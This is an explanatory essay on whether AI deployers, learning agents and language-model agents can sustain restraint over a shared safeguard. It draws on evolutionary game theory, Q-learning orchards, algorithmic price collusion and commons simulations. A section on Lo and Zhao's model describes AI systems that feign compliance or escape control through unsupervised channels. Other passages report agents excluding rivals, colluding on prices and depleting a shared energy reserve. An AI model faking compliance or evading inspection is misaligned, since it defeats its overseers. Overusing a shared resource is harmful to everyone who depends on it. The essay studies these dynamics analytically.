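Suppose restrained deployers restore the stock twice as fast as the others deplete it, so θ is 2. The last bracket becomes 3*x* − 1, and the stock recovers only when more than one third of deployers hold back. In the first equation, 1 − 2*S* is positive when less than half of the stock is left, and only then does restraint spread. Together, these two thresholds produce a cycle:

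| Deployers holding back | Stock | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| More than a third | Below half | Restraint spreads and the stock recovers |
| More than a third | Above half | Restraint declines, but the stock still grows |
| Less than a third | Above half | Restraint declines and the stock shrinks |
| Less than a third | Below half | Restraint spreads, but the stock still shrinks |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone who watches only the safeguard, because the safeguard is still improving while the norm of restraint that protects it is already breaking down. In the fourth row, deployers have begun to hold back, but too few of them to stop the safeguard's decline.

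How far the stock swings depends on how fast deployers copy each other. If 90% of deployers hold back when the stock is at half and ε is 1, the stock then swings between about 5% and 95%, and the share holding back swings between about 3% and 90%. If deployers adjust ten times faster, the stock only moves between about 31% and 69%, because they respond before it has changed much. The model also assumes that a nearly exhausted stock can recover, but a real safeguard that fell to 5% might not.

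### Leaders, followers and permanent collapse

These cycles stay the same size because the payoffs with a full stock mirror those with an empty one. With other payoffs, the swings can grow or die out. In *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) name the four incentives that determine which happens.

| State of the stock | What everyone else does | Incentive |
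|---|---|---|
| Rich | Holds back | To lead a gold rush by overusing first |
| Rich | Overuses | To follow the gold rush |
| Poor | Overuses | To lead an environmental movement by holding back first |
| Poor | Holds back | To follow the environmental movement |

When all four incentives are positive, the swings in the model of Weitz and colleagues grow if the product of the two incentives to follow exceeds the product of the two incentives to lead. Deployers then move together and overshoot, and the population spends longer and longer near each extreme before reversing. If the incentives to lead are stronger, some deployers change course early and the stock settles at an intermediate level.

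Lasting recovery depends most on the incentive to lead an environmental movement, which here means what a deployer gains by holding back while the safeguard is worn out and everyone else is overusing it. If the deployer gains nothing, the safeguard collapses for good. If the gain is too small, the safeguard can still collapse.

It is doubtful that restraint becomes the better strategy when an AI safeguard is depleted. Overwhelmed reviewers might read only the reports of people who send a few careful ones, which would make restraint most beneficial when the reviewers were busiest. But in an earlier variation on the five-deployer game, each overuse does less damage as the safeguard wears down. The advantage of overuse therefore grows from 2 with a full stock to almost 3 with an empty one, and imitation leads to permanent collapse.

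In Weitz and colleagues' model, the stock changes only through what users do. Tilman and colleagues add resources that recover by themselves, as fish do, and pollutants that break down over time. For these resources and pollutants, cycles also require the stock to respond slowly. For example, with a decaying pollutant and incentives of 2 to lead the gold rush, 1 to follow it, 1 to lead the movement and 3 to follow it, the population cycles if the environment changes slowly and settles down if it changes quickly.

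In the simplest case, where people harvest a shared resource with high or low effort, Tilman and colleagues find no cycles. The population settles into a stable mix of the two. The mix is stable because the gain from extra effort only just offsets that effort, which doesn't ensure that enough of the resource remains for other purposes. Similarly, if deployers kept sending reports until another one was no longer worth the trouble, the reviewers' backlog might stop growing only after careful review had ended.

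Cycles can return if harvesting becomes more efficient as more people do it, because this gives others a stronger incentive to join in. AI deployment may well work this way, since a popular way of mass-producing documents attracts better tools and more people who know how to use them.

Players in these populations neither remember past breaches nor threaten to punish them. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) examines how a changing environment affects players who do respond to earlier rounds.

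### Codes of ethics in small groups

In LaCroix and Mohseni's model of AI ethics guidelines, members of a population also imitate one another. The population has 100 members in groups of up to 20. Members that comply give up a fraction of their resources. Unless enough of the group complies, there is some probability that every member loses a fraction of what it has. Members usually copy others who are doing better, but sometimes copy someone doing worse or try something at random.

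Group size matters because a member of a small group is more likely to decide the outcome. Suppose groups are drawn at random from a population in which half comply, and complying uses up 10% of a member's resources. If fewer than half of a group comply, the group fails and its members face a 50% chance of losing everything. In a group of four, one member's choice decides the outcome if exactly one of the other three complies, which has a probability of 37.5%. Complying then saves the member 19% of its resources on average, more than the 10% it uses up. In a group of 20, exactly nine of the other 19 would have to comply, which has a probability of 17.6%, so complying saves only 9% on average, less than it uses up.

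The probability and size of the loss affect behaviour only through their product. A 10% chance of losing everything encourages compliance as much as a certain loss of 10%. Members respond to the loss they expect, so a real danger that nobody believes in does not encourage compliance. Compliance is also more common when the group needs a smaller fraction of its members to comply.

Based on the model, LaCroix and Mohseni favour small groups that people join voluntarily. They also favour modest agreements on single issues over long lists of principles, because each added demand is another reason to refuse. They present both ideas as tentative hypotheses to test in experiments.

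The advice about small groups is hard to apply to a shared safeguard. In the model, each group suffers only from its own failure. If ten small groups of deployers rely on the same reviewers, one group can comply perfectly and still lose them because of the other nine. Small groups help only if each has its own safeguard, such as a team of reviewers that serves no other group. The model also has no stock that overuse depletes, so a group that fails repeatedly faces the same odds every time.

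### Safe and unsafe developers in a race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) apply imitation to a race between two developers. Each takes safety precautions or skips them. Skipping them saves money and makes the developer faster, but it can cause a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has gained. The first to finish wins a large prize, or they share it if they finish together.

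Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. When the risk of disaster is below 33%, two developers do better if both skip precautions, because winning the prize sooner outweighs the danger. Above 33%, both would do better by being careful. But imitation favours carelessness until the risk reaches 78%, because a careless developer that meets a careful one wins the whole prize. Between 33% and 78%, imitation therefore leaves both developers worse off than if both were careful. With more competitors, there is no range of risk in which safety spreads without help.

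Punishing every unsafe developer can reduce the damage in this middle range. But if the punishment is effective, it also suppresses the risk-taking that benefits developers below 33%. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle range, but it would need to know how risky a technology is before anyone has used it widely.

Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to commit to safety. If both commit and one breaks its word, the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to commit faces no penalty, but developers that do commit skip precautions when competing against it. Given this choice, most developers openly take risks when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, the most successful developers commit, keep their promises and punish cheats. But if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers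 commit and cheat anyway.

Voluntary commitment works less well for a shared safeguard than in this race. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so a developer that honestly refuses to commit harms its rival only by beating it. But when a deployer honestly refuses to limit a use that erodes a shared safeguard, it weakens that safeguard for everyone else who relies on it. If the signatories responded by dropping their own limits, as they do in the model, they would make the damage worse.

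*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds the users of AI systems, who decide whether to adopt a system and how often to check on its developer. The population ends up in one of three states: users avoid unsafe systems, widely adopt unsafe ones, or widely adopt safe ones. Users widely adopt safe systems only if the penalty for unsafe systems exceeds the extra cost of making them safe, and checks are cheap enough for users to keep making them at least occasionally. If users trust developers completely, developers lose a reason to make their systems safe. A norm of restraint may have a similar weakness, because a long period of good behaviour makes checking seem like a waste of money.

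### Farms that trade only with those who share

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) is the most detailed study of enforcement by imitation. It combines evolutionary theory with a simulation that uses a language model to examine whether a population of AI agents can keep benefiting humans when doing so slows the agents' own growth.

The agents run farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and each needs a partner of the other type to make beer. In every round, the agents meet in random pairs and see each other's principles before deciding whether to trade. If both agree, each gets some beer, sends part of it to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms then die, and the farms that invested more are more likely to take over the vacant places.

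*Altruists* send half of their beer to humans and trade with anyone. They die out because selfish farms sell to the same partners, invest twice as much and win about twice as many new farms.

*Enforcers* also share, and refuse to trade with farms that don't share. This protects them from selfish farms but not from altruists, who share without enforcing anything. As long as everybody shares, altruists do as well as enforcers, so they can become more common by chance. Once they are common enough, selfish farms have partners to trade with and sharing breaks down. Adding a rule against trading with non-enforcers recreates the problem, since some farms can then drop that rule.

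*Norm enforcers* avoid the unravelling by rejecting any partner that lacks the full set of rules, including the rule to reject such partners. A rare farm that drops any part of the norm finds almost nobody to trade with, so a population of norm enforcers is evolutionarily stable.

This protection fails when breaches keep occurring in a finite population. Norm enforcers share half of their beer, so they grow faster than selfish farms only while they make up more than two thirds of the population. Below that share, selfish farms take over. In a simplified model with ten farms, one selfish newcomer has a 2.6% chance of eventually replacing nine norm enforcers, while one norm enforcer has only a 0.005% chance of replacing nine selfish farms. If both kinds of newcomer are rare and equally common, the population spends about 500 times as long in the selfish state as in the sharing one.

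*Pragmatic norm enforcers* share and exclude others only when they are a large majority. Otherwise they behave exactly like selfish farms, so they are at no disadvantage. If their numbers reach the threshold by chance, they start to enforce the norm and gain an advantage. If half of the beer goes to humans, this threshold must be at least two thirds of the population. In the simplified model, the population then consists only of pragmatic enforcers at least half of the time, provided that changes of type are very rare.

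Chassang tested all four sets of principles with 100 farms over 100 rounds, repeating each test ten times. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna model made each farm's decisions, guided by that farm's written principles. It also revised the principles after every round, so they could drift.

| Principles at the start | Beer produced | Beer sent to humans | Share sent to humans | Completed trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
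| Altruist | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Enforcer | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

The norm enforcers sent humans a larger share of their beer than the plain enforcers did, but hardly any more in total, because they turned down so many trades. Pragmatic enforcers sent both the largest share and the most beer. Sharing still declined in every case, and by the last 20 rounds the first three populations sent only about 6% of their beer to humans. Their commitments usually faded gradually, as advice about growth and seeds replaced them.

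The pragmatic farms in the simulation also differed from those in the theory. Their principles required them to send humans 30% of their beer even when a partner had made no commitment to share, whereas in the theory they send nothing when enforcers are in the minority. Some of their advantage may therefore come from this minimum rather than from well-timed enforcement. Giving the other populations the same minimum would help separate the two effects.

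### What carries over from farms to firms

Chassang intends the results to apply to firms as well as AI agents, and some of the mechanism does. A company's principles can fade through a series of sensible-looking revisions, as the farms' did. Companies also depend on cloud providers, large customers and insurers, which could refuse to deal with deployers that overuse a safeguard. That would punish overuse without adding to it.

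The model fits AI companies less well in other respects. Farms can read each other's principles before they trade, but a company's published policy may differ from its practice. Enforcement also depends on farms needing many partners, so it would do little against a company that owned most of its supply chain. The farms can't be deterred, since they follow inherited principles until others replace them. A company can foresee losing its partners and comply to avoid it, which should make enforcement easier than in the model.

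Another advantage deployers have over the farms is that they benefit from the safeguard they protect. Beer sent to humans does nothing for the farms, so even a population made up entirely of sharers is worse off because of its norm.

But the simulation has no stock that overuse can deplete, which may make pragmatic enforcement look better than it would be in practice. A pragmatic farm that stops sharing for 20 rounds can start again as if nothing had happened. If deployers stop holding back whenever they are in the minority, the safeguard may be gone by the time they form a majority again. Deployers could compromise by keeping some minimum of restraint at all times and adopting the more burdensome limits only when most others comply, much as the simulated farms did.

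### Commitments that help the people who exploit them

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes how a technology that guarantees good behaviour could remove the people who want to use it. In its model, people choose AI agents to act for them in a game where each side can cooperate or defect. A *moral AI* can only cooperate, and the other side can see that a person is using one. Some people are selfish, and others are *conditional cooperators*, who want to cooperate if they expect the other side to do so.

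In Ao and Wu's example, each person gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Without moral AI, conditional cooperators trust each other enough to cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population, but with it, some of them start to cooperate once they make up more than a sixth.

Suppose conditional cooperators make up 30% of the population. Without moral AI, everyone defects and earns 1, so neither type gains on the other. When moral AI is available, about 53% of conditional cooperators adopt it. Selfish people exploit these adopters, while other conditional cooperators cooperate with them. Selfish people now earn 1.64 on average and conditional cooperators 1.10, so the selfish type spreads until conditional cooperators are only a sixth of the population. By then nobody uses moral AI. It has produced some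 cooperation for a while, but fewer people are willing to cooperate than if it had never been available.

The damage is smaller when the commitment is harder to see, because moral AI is then less useful. If people recognise the commitment only 80% of the time, the decline stops at 21% instead of 17%. But a small chance that the AI lets its user defect prolongs the decline, because it makes adoption more attractive.

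The more useful remedy is a right to refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't use moral AI. There is then an equilibrium in which both types use it and earn 3, so the selfish type has no advantage. Other equilibria still favour the selfish type, so this right doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

The model is about people's preferences, but a company that publicly binds itself to protect a safeguard faces a similar danger. It may persuade like-minded rivals to hold back, but it also shows the rest that it will keep holding back even if they overuse the safeguard. Companies that make such promises may do better if the promises apply only among those who make them, or if a rival that overuses the safeguard loses something it needs.

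### Penalties that reward appearances

Most of the models so far suggest that stronger sanctions help. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find that this has a limit when the people applying the sanctions make mistakes. They model competing families of AI systems whose growth people can restrict. A system can serve itself, comply, pretend to comply, or escape control by spreading through unsupervised channels.

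In their example, compliance reduces growth by 10%, pretence by 15% and escape by 20%. Inspectors misjudge 10% of the systems that neither pretend nor escape, so they sometimes punish a compliant system or leave a self-serving one unpunished. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what it would be without these reductions and penalties.

| Penalty | Self-serving | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
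|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of growth | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% of growth | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% of growth | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliance grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, a self-serving system does better. Above it, an honest system loses so much from mistaken punishment that it does worse than one that puts its effort into looking good.

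Better inspection works more reliably than a heavier penalty. If inspectors misjudged 5% of systems instead of 10%, compliance would do best at any penalty above about 11%, up to a total ban on growth. But if inspectors still misjudged 10% and pretence reduced growth by only 11%, compliance would not do best at any penalty.

The upper limit depends on the assumption that pretence always succeeds. If inspectors sometimes caught it, heavier penalties would deter pretence too. The model describes families of AI systems, but companies face similar choices. A deployer could cut its use of a safeguard, produce paperwork suggesting it had, or move the use to a subsidiary that nobody inspects. A regulator that raised fines without improving its inspections might see more of the last two.

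Compliance that depends on penalties also fades when they end. Lo and Zhao give an example in which full compliance reduces growth by 5% per generation and brings no benefit once control has stopped. After 50 generations, the ratio of compliant to self-serving systems falls to about 8% of its starting value. Companies may adjust faster or slower, but those that complied only because of the penalties would have the same reason to stop.

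## What trial-and-error learners do with a shared resource

Imitation requires a rival worth copying, but a deployer can also learn from its own results by repeating what went well. In *reinforcement learning*, the machine version of this, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually favours those that brought higher rewards. A company that adjusts its product every week to raise a single sales figure learns in much the same way.

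Trial-and-error learners may never reach an equilibrium in which everyone holds back, even if one exists. They have to discover it, and they feel the gain from overuse immediately but the damage only later.

### Two learners and a shrinking stock

Suppose two deployers share a safeguard. In each period, holding back earns a deployer 2 times the fraction of the stock that remains, and overuse earns 3 times that fraction. Each overuse removes 10 percentage points of the stock. A stock below full regains 10 points whenever both hold back. Neither deployer knows these rules. Each tries both actions once, then always picks the one that earned more when it last tried them.

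| Period | Stock at the start | What both do | Result for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Hold back | 2.0 |
| 2 | 100% | Overuse | 3.0 |
| 3 | 80% | Overuse | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | Overuse | 1.8 |
| 5 | 40% | Hold back | 0.8 |
| 6 | 50% | Overuse | 1.5 |
| 7 | 30% | Overuse | 0.9 |
| 8 | 10% | Overuse | 0.3 |

In period 5, both deployers try restraint again, but the stock is by then so low that restraint earns only 0.8. They return to overuse, even though earlier overuse caused the low payoff. After eight periods the stock is gone and each has earned 12.7. Restraint throughout would have earned each 16 and left the safeguard intact. With a discount factor of 0.9, trigger strategies could have sustained this restraint.

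A common algorithm called *Q-learning* can avoid this mistake. It keeps a table with one entry for each combination of situation and action, and after every action it updates one entry:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (reward + *d* × best entry for the next situation)

The number α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and the discount factor *d* sets how much weight later rewards get. The two deployers above used an α of 1 and a *d* of 0, and ignored the stock when choosing. A learner that considers the stock and gives weight to later rewards can discover that a full stock is worth preserving. But if others use the same stock, they may take what it leaves.

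### Harvesters that learned to exclude each other

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put agents that learn through a version of Q-learning into a simulated orchard. Agents earn a reward for each apple they collect. An empty spot has a 10% chance per time step of growing a new apple if more than four apples remain nearby, but only a 1% chance if one or two remain, and no chance if none do. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the orchard resets. Agents can also tag each other with a beam, which removes the target for 25 steps but doesn't directly change anyone's reward.

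A single agent on a small map learned to harvest an apple orchard sustainably, but twelve agents on a larger map did not. For about 900 episodes, the twelve wandered and gathered apples inefficiently, so the orchard stayed healthy. Then they became good at harvesting, and the orchard collapsed in episode after episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

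The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 episodes and eventually slightly exceeded its original level. The agents had learned to tag each other, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time. When the researchers disabled the tagging beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. The recovery therefore came from excluding rivals and doesn't show that the agents had learned a norm of restraint.

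In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others, who generally depleted the rest of the map. When all twelve could tag, inequality was greater on maps with walled areas that were easy to guard. A deployer could similarly hire the best reviewers for itself, which would improve its own checks but leave everyone else competing for the remaining reviewers.

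Later simulations showed the same rise and fall. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), group reward peaked and then settled well below that peak, both for ordinary learners and for learners averse to inequality. Only agents whose rewards included both altruism and fairness kept improving. Other researchers change what the agents can observe. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) lets all agents see the same arbitrary signal, which can help them develop conventions about when to harvest, and *Gossip Agents* (2026) proposes reputation as an alternative to tagging.

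The resets limit what we can learn from these simulations about real safeguards. Perolat's agents ruined their orchard for hundreds of episodes before they found a way to preserve it, and they received a new one each time. Deployers that drive away experienced reviewers can't start again with the same team.

### Norms learned from public sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave agents a way to learn what their group disapproves of. Each agent sees who punished whom and in what circumstances, and uses these records to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent then receives a small reward for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty for punishing when it doesn't.

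The researchers tested this in two games where agents are tempted to leave the work to others. In one, berries grow faster when most are the same colour, but replanting takes time an agent could spend eating. In the other, apples grow only if agents clean up pollution, and the agents must agree on which of two kinds to clean. Across 20 runs of the first game and 10 of the second, groups with the classifier earned more on average than groups without it, even after subtracting the reward they lost to punishment. The groups with the classifier punished at least as often, so the improvement came from punishing different behaviour.

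The method amplifies whatever pattern appears first, even a bad one. Half of the agents in the berry game preferred red berries and half preferred green, but some groups settled on blue, which none of them preferred. An industry could likewise settle on a limit that is easy to enforce but does little to protect the safeguard.

Agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than agents that saw every punishment. This suggests that deployers trying to enforce a norm should prefer public records of breaches to private complaints. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, group earnings rose quickly and then declined, possibly because the classifiers forgot how to recognise misbehaviour once it had become rare. The researchers therefore had to stop the classifiers' learning partway through.

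These agents had a built-in reward for enforcing the norm, which companies lack. They also changed colour depending on their last action, so free riders were easy to spot. The experiment shows that learners can pick up a norm from public sanctions if something already motivates them to sanction. It doesn't show where that motivation would come from among competing deployers.

### Pricing programs that learn not to undercut

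Research on pricing offers better evidence that selfish learners can restrain themselves. A seller gains by undercutting its rivals, but if all sellers do it, they all earn less. Keeping prices high is therefore a form of restraint, although it makes customers pay more.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each program chose one of 15 prices in every period after seeing both prices from the period before, so its table of learned values had 3,375 entries. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude. Across a wide range of settings, their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers, but still substantial.

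When one program cut its price, the other cut its own, then both gradually returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. Other results fit this interpretation. With a discount factor of 0.95, the programs gained over 80% of the possible extra profit, but with a factor of 0.35 they gained only 16%. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish, also gained little.

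Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and reached a different conclusion. They also found high prices and the same response to a price cut. Cutting the price once and then returning to normal lost money in 92% of pairs. But when they forced a program to raise its price, its partner usually lowered its own, just as it did after a cut, which is odd for a rule meant to deter undercutting.

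With learning switched off, programs paired with partners from different training runs kept only about a fifth of the price increase that the original pairs had achieved. Other tests paired the programs with a trigger strategy, which keeps prices high until its partner undercuts it and then stops cooperating permanently. In these tests, 77% of programs undercut it within four periods.

A program could have profited from undercutting if it had planned well. The best possible response to each partner would have raised profits by 17.5% on average, and still by 10.4% in five pairs that the researchers trained until they met Calvano's stricter test of stability. The programs never found these strategies because they had stopped experimenting.

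For deployers, a long period of restraint may therefore be only a habit between particular rivals. A newcomer could end it, as could a cheap new tool that prompts one of them to experiment. In Calvano's test, programs with new partners could partly rebuild their high prices by relearning, but this took tens of thousands of periods.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested newer algorithms that learn faster. They could learn to collude within about 50,000 periods, compared with around 850,000 in a typical setting of the original study. If prices change every hour, that is about six years instead of 97. In 36% of cases, the programs' punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that strategies can pass this test and still lose to a better-planned deviation.

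There is also evidence from real markets. Frick cites research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. The increase took about two years.

### Which equilibrium learning favours

The folk theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Wang and Wu (2026) answer this question for one family of learning rules in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*. Their players form beliefs about how the others behave, act on them for a while and replace beliefs that don't fit what they observe. They also experiment occasionally, and more often when they are doing badly.

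A player with poor results is the most likely to disturb an arrangement. In the long run, the group spends nearly all of its time in arrangements where the worst-off player does as well as possible. Wang and Wu prove that this makes collusion inevitable among firms choosing how much to produce, provided they are patient enough, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough. A longer memory never makes the worst-off player's outcome worse.

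In the five-deployer game, this rule favours restraint. Every overuse reduces the group's total by 2, so no arrangement can give all five deployers more than the 0 they get when everyone holds back. If four deployers tolerate one that always overuses the safeguard, the four get less than 0 and keep experimenting until the arrangement breaks down.

Wang and Wu's model gives the most encouraging theoretical result for learned restraint, but the result depends on being able to start again. Each round of learning begins with newly drawn starting conditions, so a resource that the players exhausted in one round can be full in the next. Wang and Wu also designed the learning rule, and deployers may not follow it. A company that is falling behind might experiment with more overuse, and its rivals might not have time to recover from the results.

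### How to break learned restraint

In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) try to prevent collusion by changing how programs learn. Their method penalises a program for behaving differently after a rival undercuts it than after a rival cooperates. It also trains the program on invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate.

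Combining the penalty with the invented experiences reduced collusion between two sellers from 0.88 to about 0.003, on a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit. The penalty alone helped only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly helped. With three sellers, a stronger penalty was needed to bring collusion close to zero. Because the method penalises any reaction to a rival's last move, its success doesn't show whether the original reaction was a punishment.

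A single participant who behaves differently can have a similar effect. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer. All sellers begin in an equilibrium, and then one switches to a *no-regret* strategy, which over time earns about as much as the best fixed price would have. This seller represents a person who sets prices by hand with a simple rule.

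With *N* sellers and a maximum price of 1, a typical seller earns at most about 1/*N*. In an equilibrium, it can't earn more by switching to a no-regret strategy. But a no-regret seller always earns a reasonable share of the available profit, so its profit can be that low only if the market price is low too. In one equilibrium that Collina and colleagues construct, a single switch reduces the price from 1 to about 0.52 with five sellers and about 0.10 with fifty.

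The price can stay high if the seller that switches was the most profitable one, or if the others adapt to the switch. Deployers might adapt similarly by tolerating one rival's overuse and continuing to limit their own use. They have more reason to do so than sellers, because one overuser of a safeguard does only part of the possible damage, whereas one undercutter can take the whole market.

### Prices recover more easily than safeguards

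| | Pricing programs | Deployers that share a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of players | Usually two to four in experiments | A few leading developers, but far more businesses that use their models |
| Feedback | Profit after every price change | Immediate gains, with damage months or years later |
| Visibility | Every past price | Reports are easy to count, but training methods are hard to see |
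| Reversibility | Prices can rise again after a price war | Skill and trust may take years to rebuild |

The most serious difference is reversibility. Learners have to make mistakes. A price war costs sellers some profit but leaves the market in place, whereas mistakes with a safeguard use up the safeguard that the learners are supposed to preserve.

Slow feedback is nearly as harmful. At one decision per quarter, the 50,000 periods that Frick's programs needed would take 12,500 years. Companies don't learn this blindly, because they can think ahead, talk to each other and study what happened elsewhere. The simulations apply better to automated agents that adjust themselves to a short-term target, such as a bug-hunting agent rewarded for each report that reviewers accept. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that AI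 systems can change in days while organisations take months, and that a group may find it hard or impossible to leave a bad equilibrium. If so, agents could exhaust a team of reviewers before anyone changed the rules.

Poor visibility and a larger number of competitors are less decisive. In one of Sivachandran and Paleja's tests, sellers that saw only a noisy version of their rivals' choices still colluded, but less. The leading AI developers are also few enough for their market to resemble the ones in these experiments.

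Measures against price collusion could also weaken useful restraint. If deployers' agents could not respond to a rival's overuse, they would be back in the one-decision game, where all five overuse the safeguard. Preventing rivals from seeing each other's actions would do similar damage, and competition law that limits agreements between companies might too.

Sivachandran and Paleja's method lets its designer choose which behaviour counts as cooperation, so it could target only coordination that harms outsiders. The choice is simple when sellers raise prices and customers get nothing in return, but harder when deployers agree to produce less machine-written work, because that would protect reviewers and could also raise prices.

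## Experiments with language-model agents that share a resource

Deployers increasingly let language-model agents make everyday decisions about AI use. A company may tell an agent to look for security flaws and report them, and the agent decides how many reports to send and how thoroughly to check each one. Agents make such decisions too quickly and too often for people to approve them individually, as Willis, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), so people can only oversee the general instructions. A norm of restraint among companies therefore depends partly on what their agents do when nobody has told them how much of a shared resource to use.

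Automated systems have already damaged shared resources by accident. Willis and colleagues mention programs gathering training data for language models that sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went offline.

Language models are trained on text that includes discussions of overfishing, and they can reason about a resource before they act. They therefore don't have to discover the danger of overuse by trial and error, as the pricing programs and apple harvesters did. Researchers have tested whether this knowledge and reasoning are enough to prevent overuse.

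### From GovSim to a draining energy reserve

In the usual experiment, several agents share a stock. Each round, they learn how much is left and decide how much to take, and the remainder then grows. Some versions let the agents talk to each other. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, the starting point for this work, which simulates a fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. Reid and colleagues recount that agents with neutral instructions usually depleted the resource quickly, although they could have used it sustainably. Reid and colleagues suspect that an agent may overlook sustainability unless it is an explicit goal.

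In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which depletion begins. Four copies of the same model each managed one user's electricity for 24 rounds, without knowing when the game would end. Each user needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and generated a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day, so the group needed another 11 kWh per round from a shared reserve. The reserve held up to 60 kWh, started half full and grew back fastest when half full. Each agent's goal was to keep its own user's electricity running. The agents were told that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone, but they weren't asked to preserve the reserve. They could not communicate or see what the others took.

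The researchers changed only how fast the reserve grew back. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with ten runs per model in each condition.

| Group's demand per round | Most that can grow back per round | Average shortfall below the half-full level |
|---|---|---|
| 11 kWh | 13.75 kWh | None |
| 11 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% to 0.5%, depending on the model |
| 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 13% to 36% |
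| 11 kWh | 9.17 kWh | 39% to 58% |

Even in the last condition, the agents had to give up very little. Demand exceeded regrowth by 1.83 kWh at the start, or less than half a kWh per agent, and they could have switched off that much flexible demand. If they had met all their demand and the storage had not worn out, the reserve would have fallen by 1.8 kWh in the first round and 6.6 kWh in the ninth, and run out in the tenth. The decline speeds up because a smaller reserve grows back more slowly. The actual groups lasted longer, but 29 out of 30 emptied the reserve, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model. They then had to rely on emergency power from the grid, and over 93% of their emergency power use came in the second half of the game.

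Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested players with a discount factor of 0.95 would preserve the reserve, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion. With a factor of 0.90, such players would deplete it about as badly as the worst of the three models did. The agents therefore behaved like impatient players, though poor planning or a failure to understand regrowth could also be the cause. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10% but did not help the other two models.

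Patient companies may therefore not be enough to sustain a restraint norm, since a company can care a great deal about having good reviewers next year and still use agents that act as if it didn't.

### Groups of four and groups of 64

Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups by asking models to write strategies in advance. Each model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program that played the game. They collected 9,216 strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half came from prompts that favoured the group and half from prompts that favoured the individual. The programs played for 20 rounds in groups of up to 256.

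In the commons game, an overuser takes twice as much as a player who holds back. Half of the stock remains and grows back fully if everyone holds back, but the stock runs out and never recovers if everyone overuses it. The other two games are a public goods game and one in which at least half of the group must contribute to prevent a disaster.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and a type of prompt and were more likely to copy users with higher scores. The table shows the final population. Welfare is on a scale from the worst possible total result (0%) to the best (100%).

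| Game | Groups of 4: users favouring the group | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: users favouring the group | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

Much of the difference comes from the rules of the commons game. Suppose one player always overuses the stock and everyone else always holds back. In a group of four, the stock shrinks to less than half its full size over the 20 rounds, and the overuser collects only 15% more than it would have by holding back. In a group of 64, the stock stays above 98% of its full size, and the overuser collects 97% more. A second overuser also does far more harm in a small group. If two of four players overuse the stock, they ruin it, and each collects less than a third of what it would have if everyone had held back.

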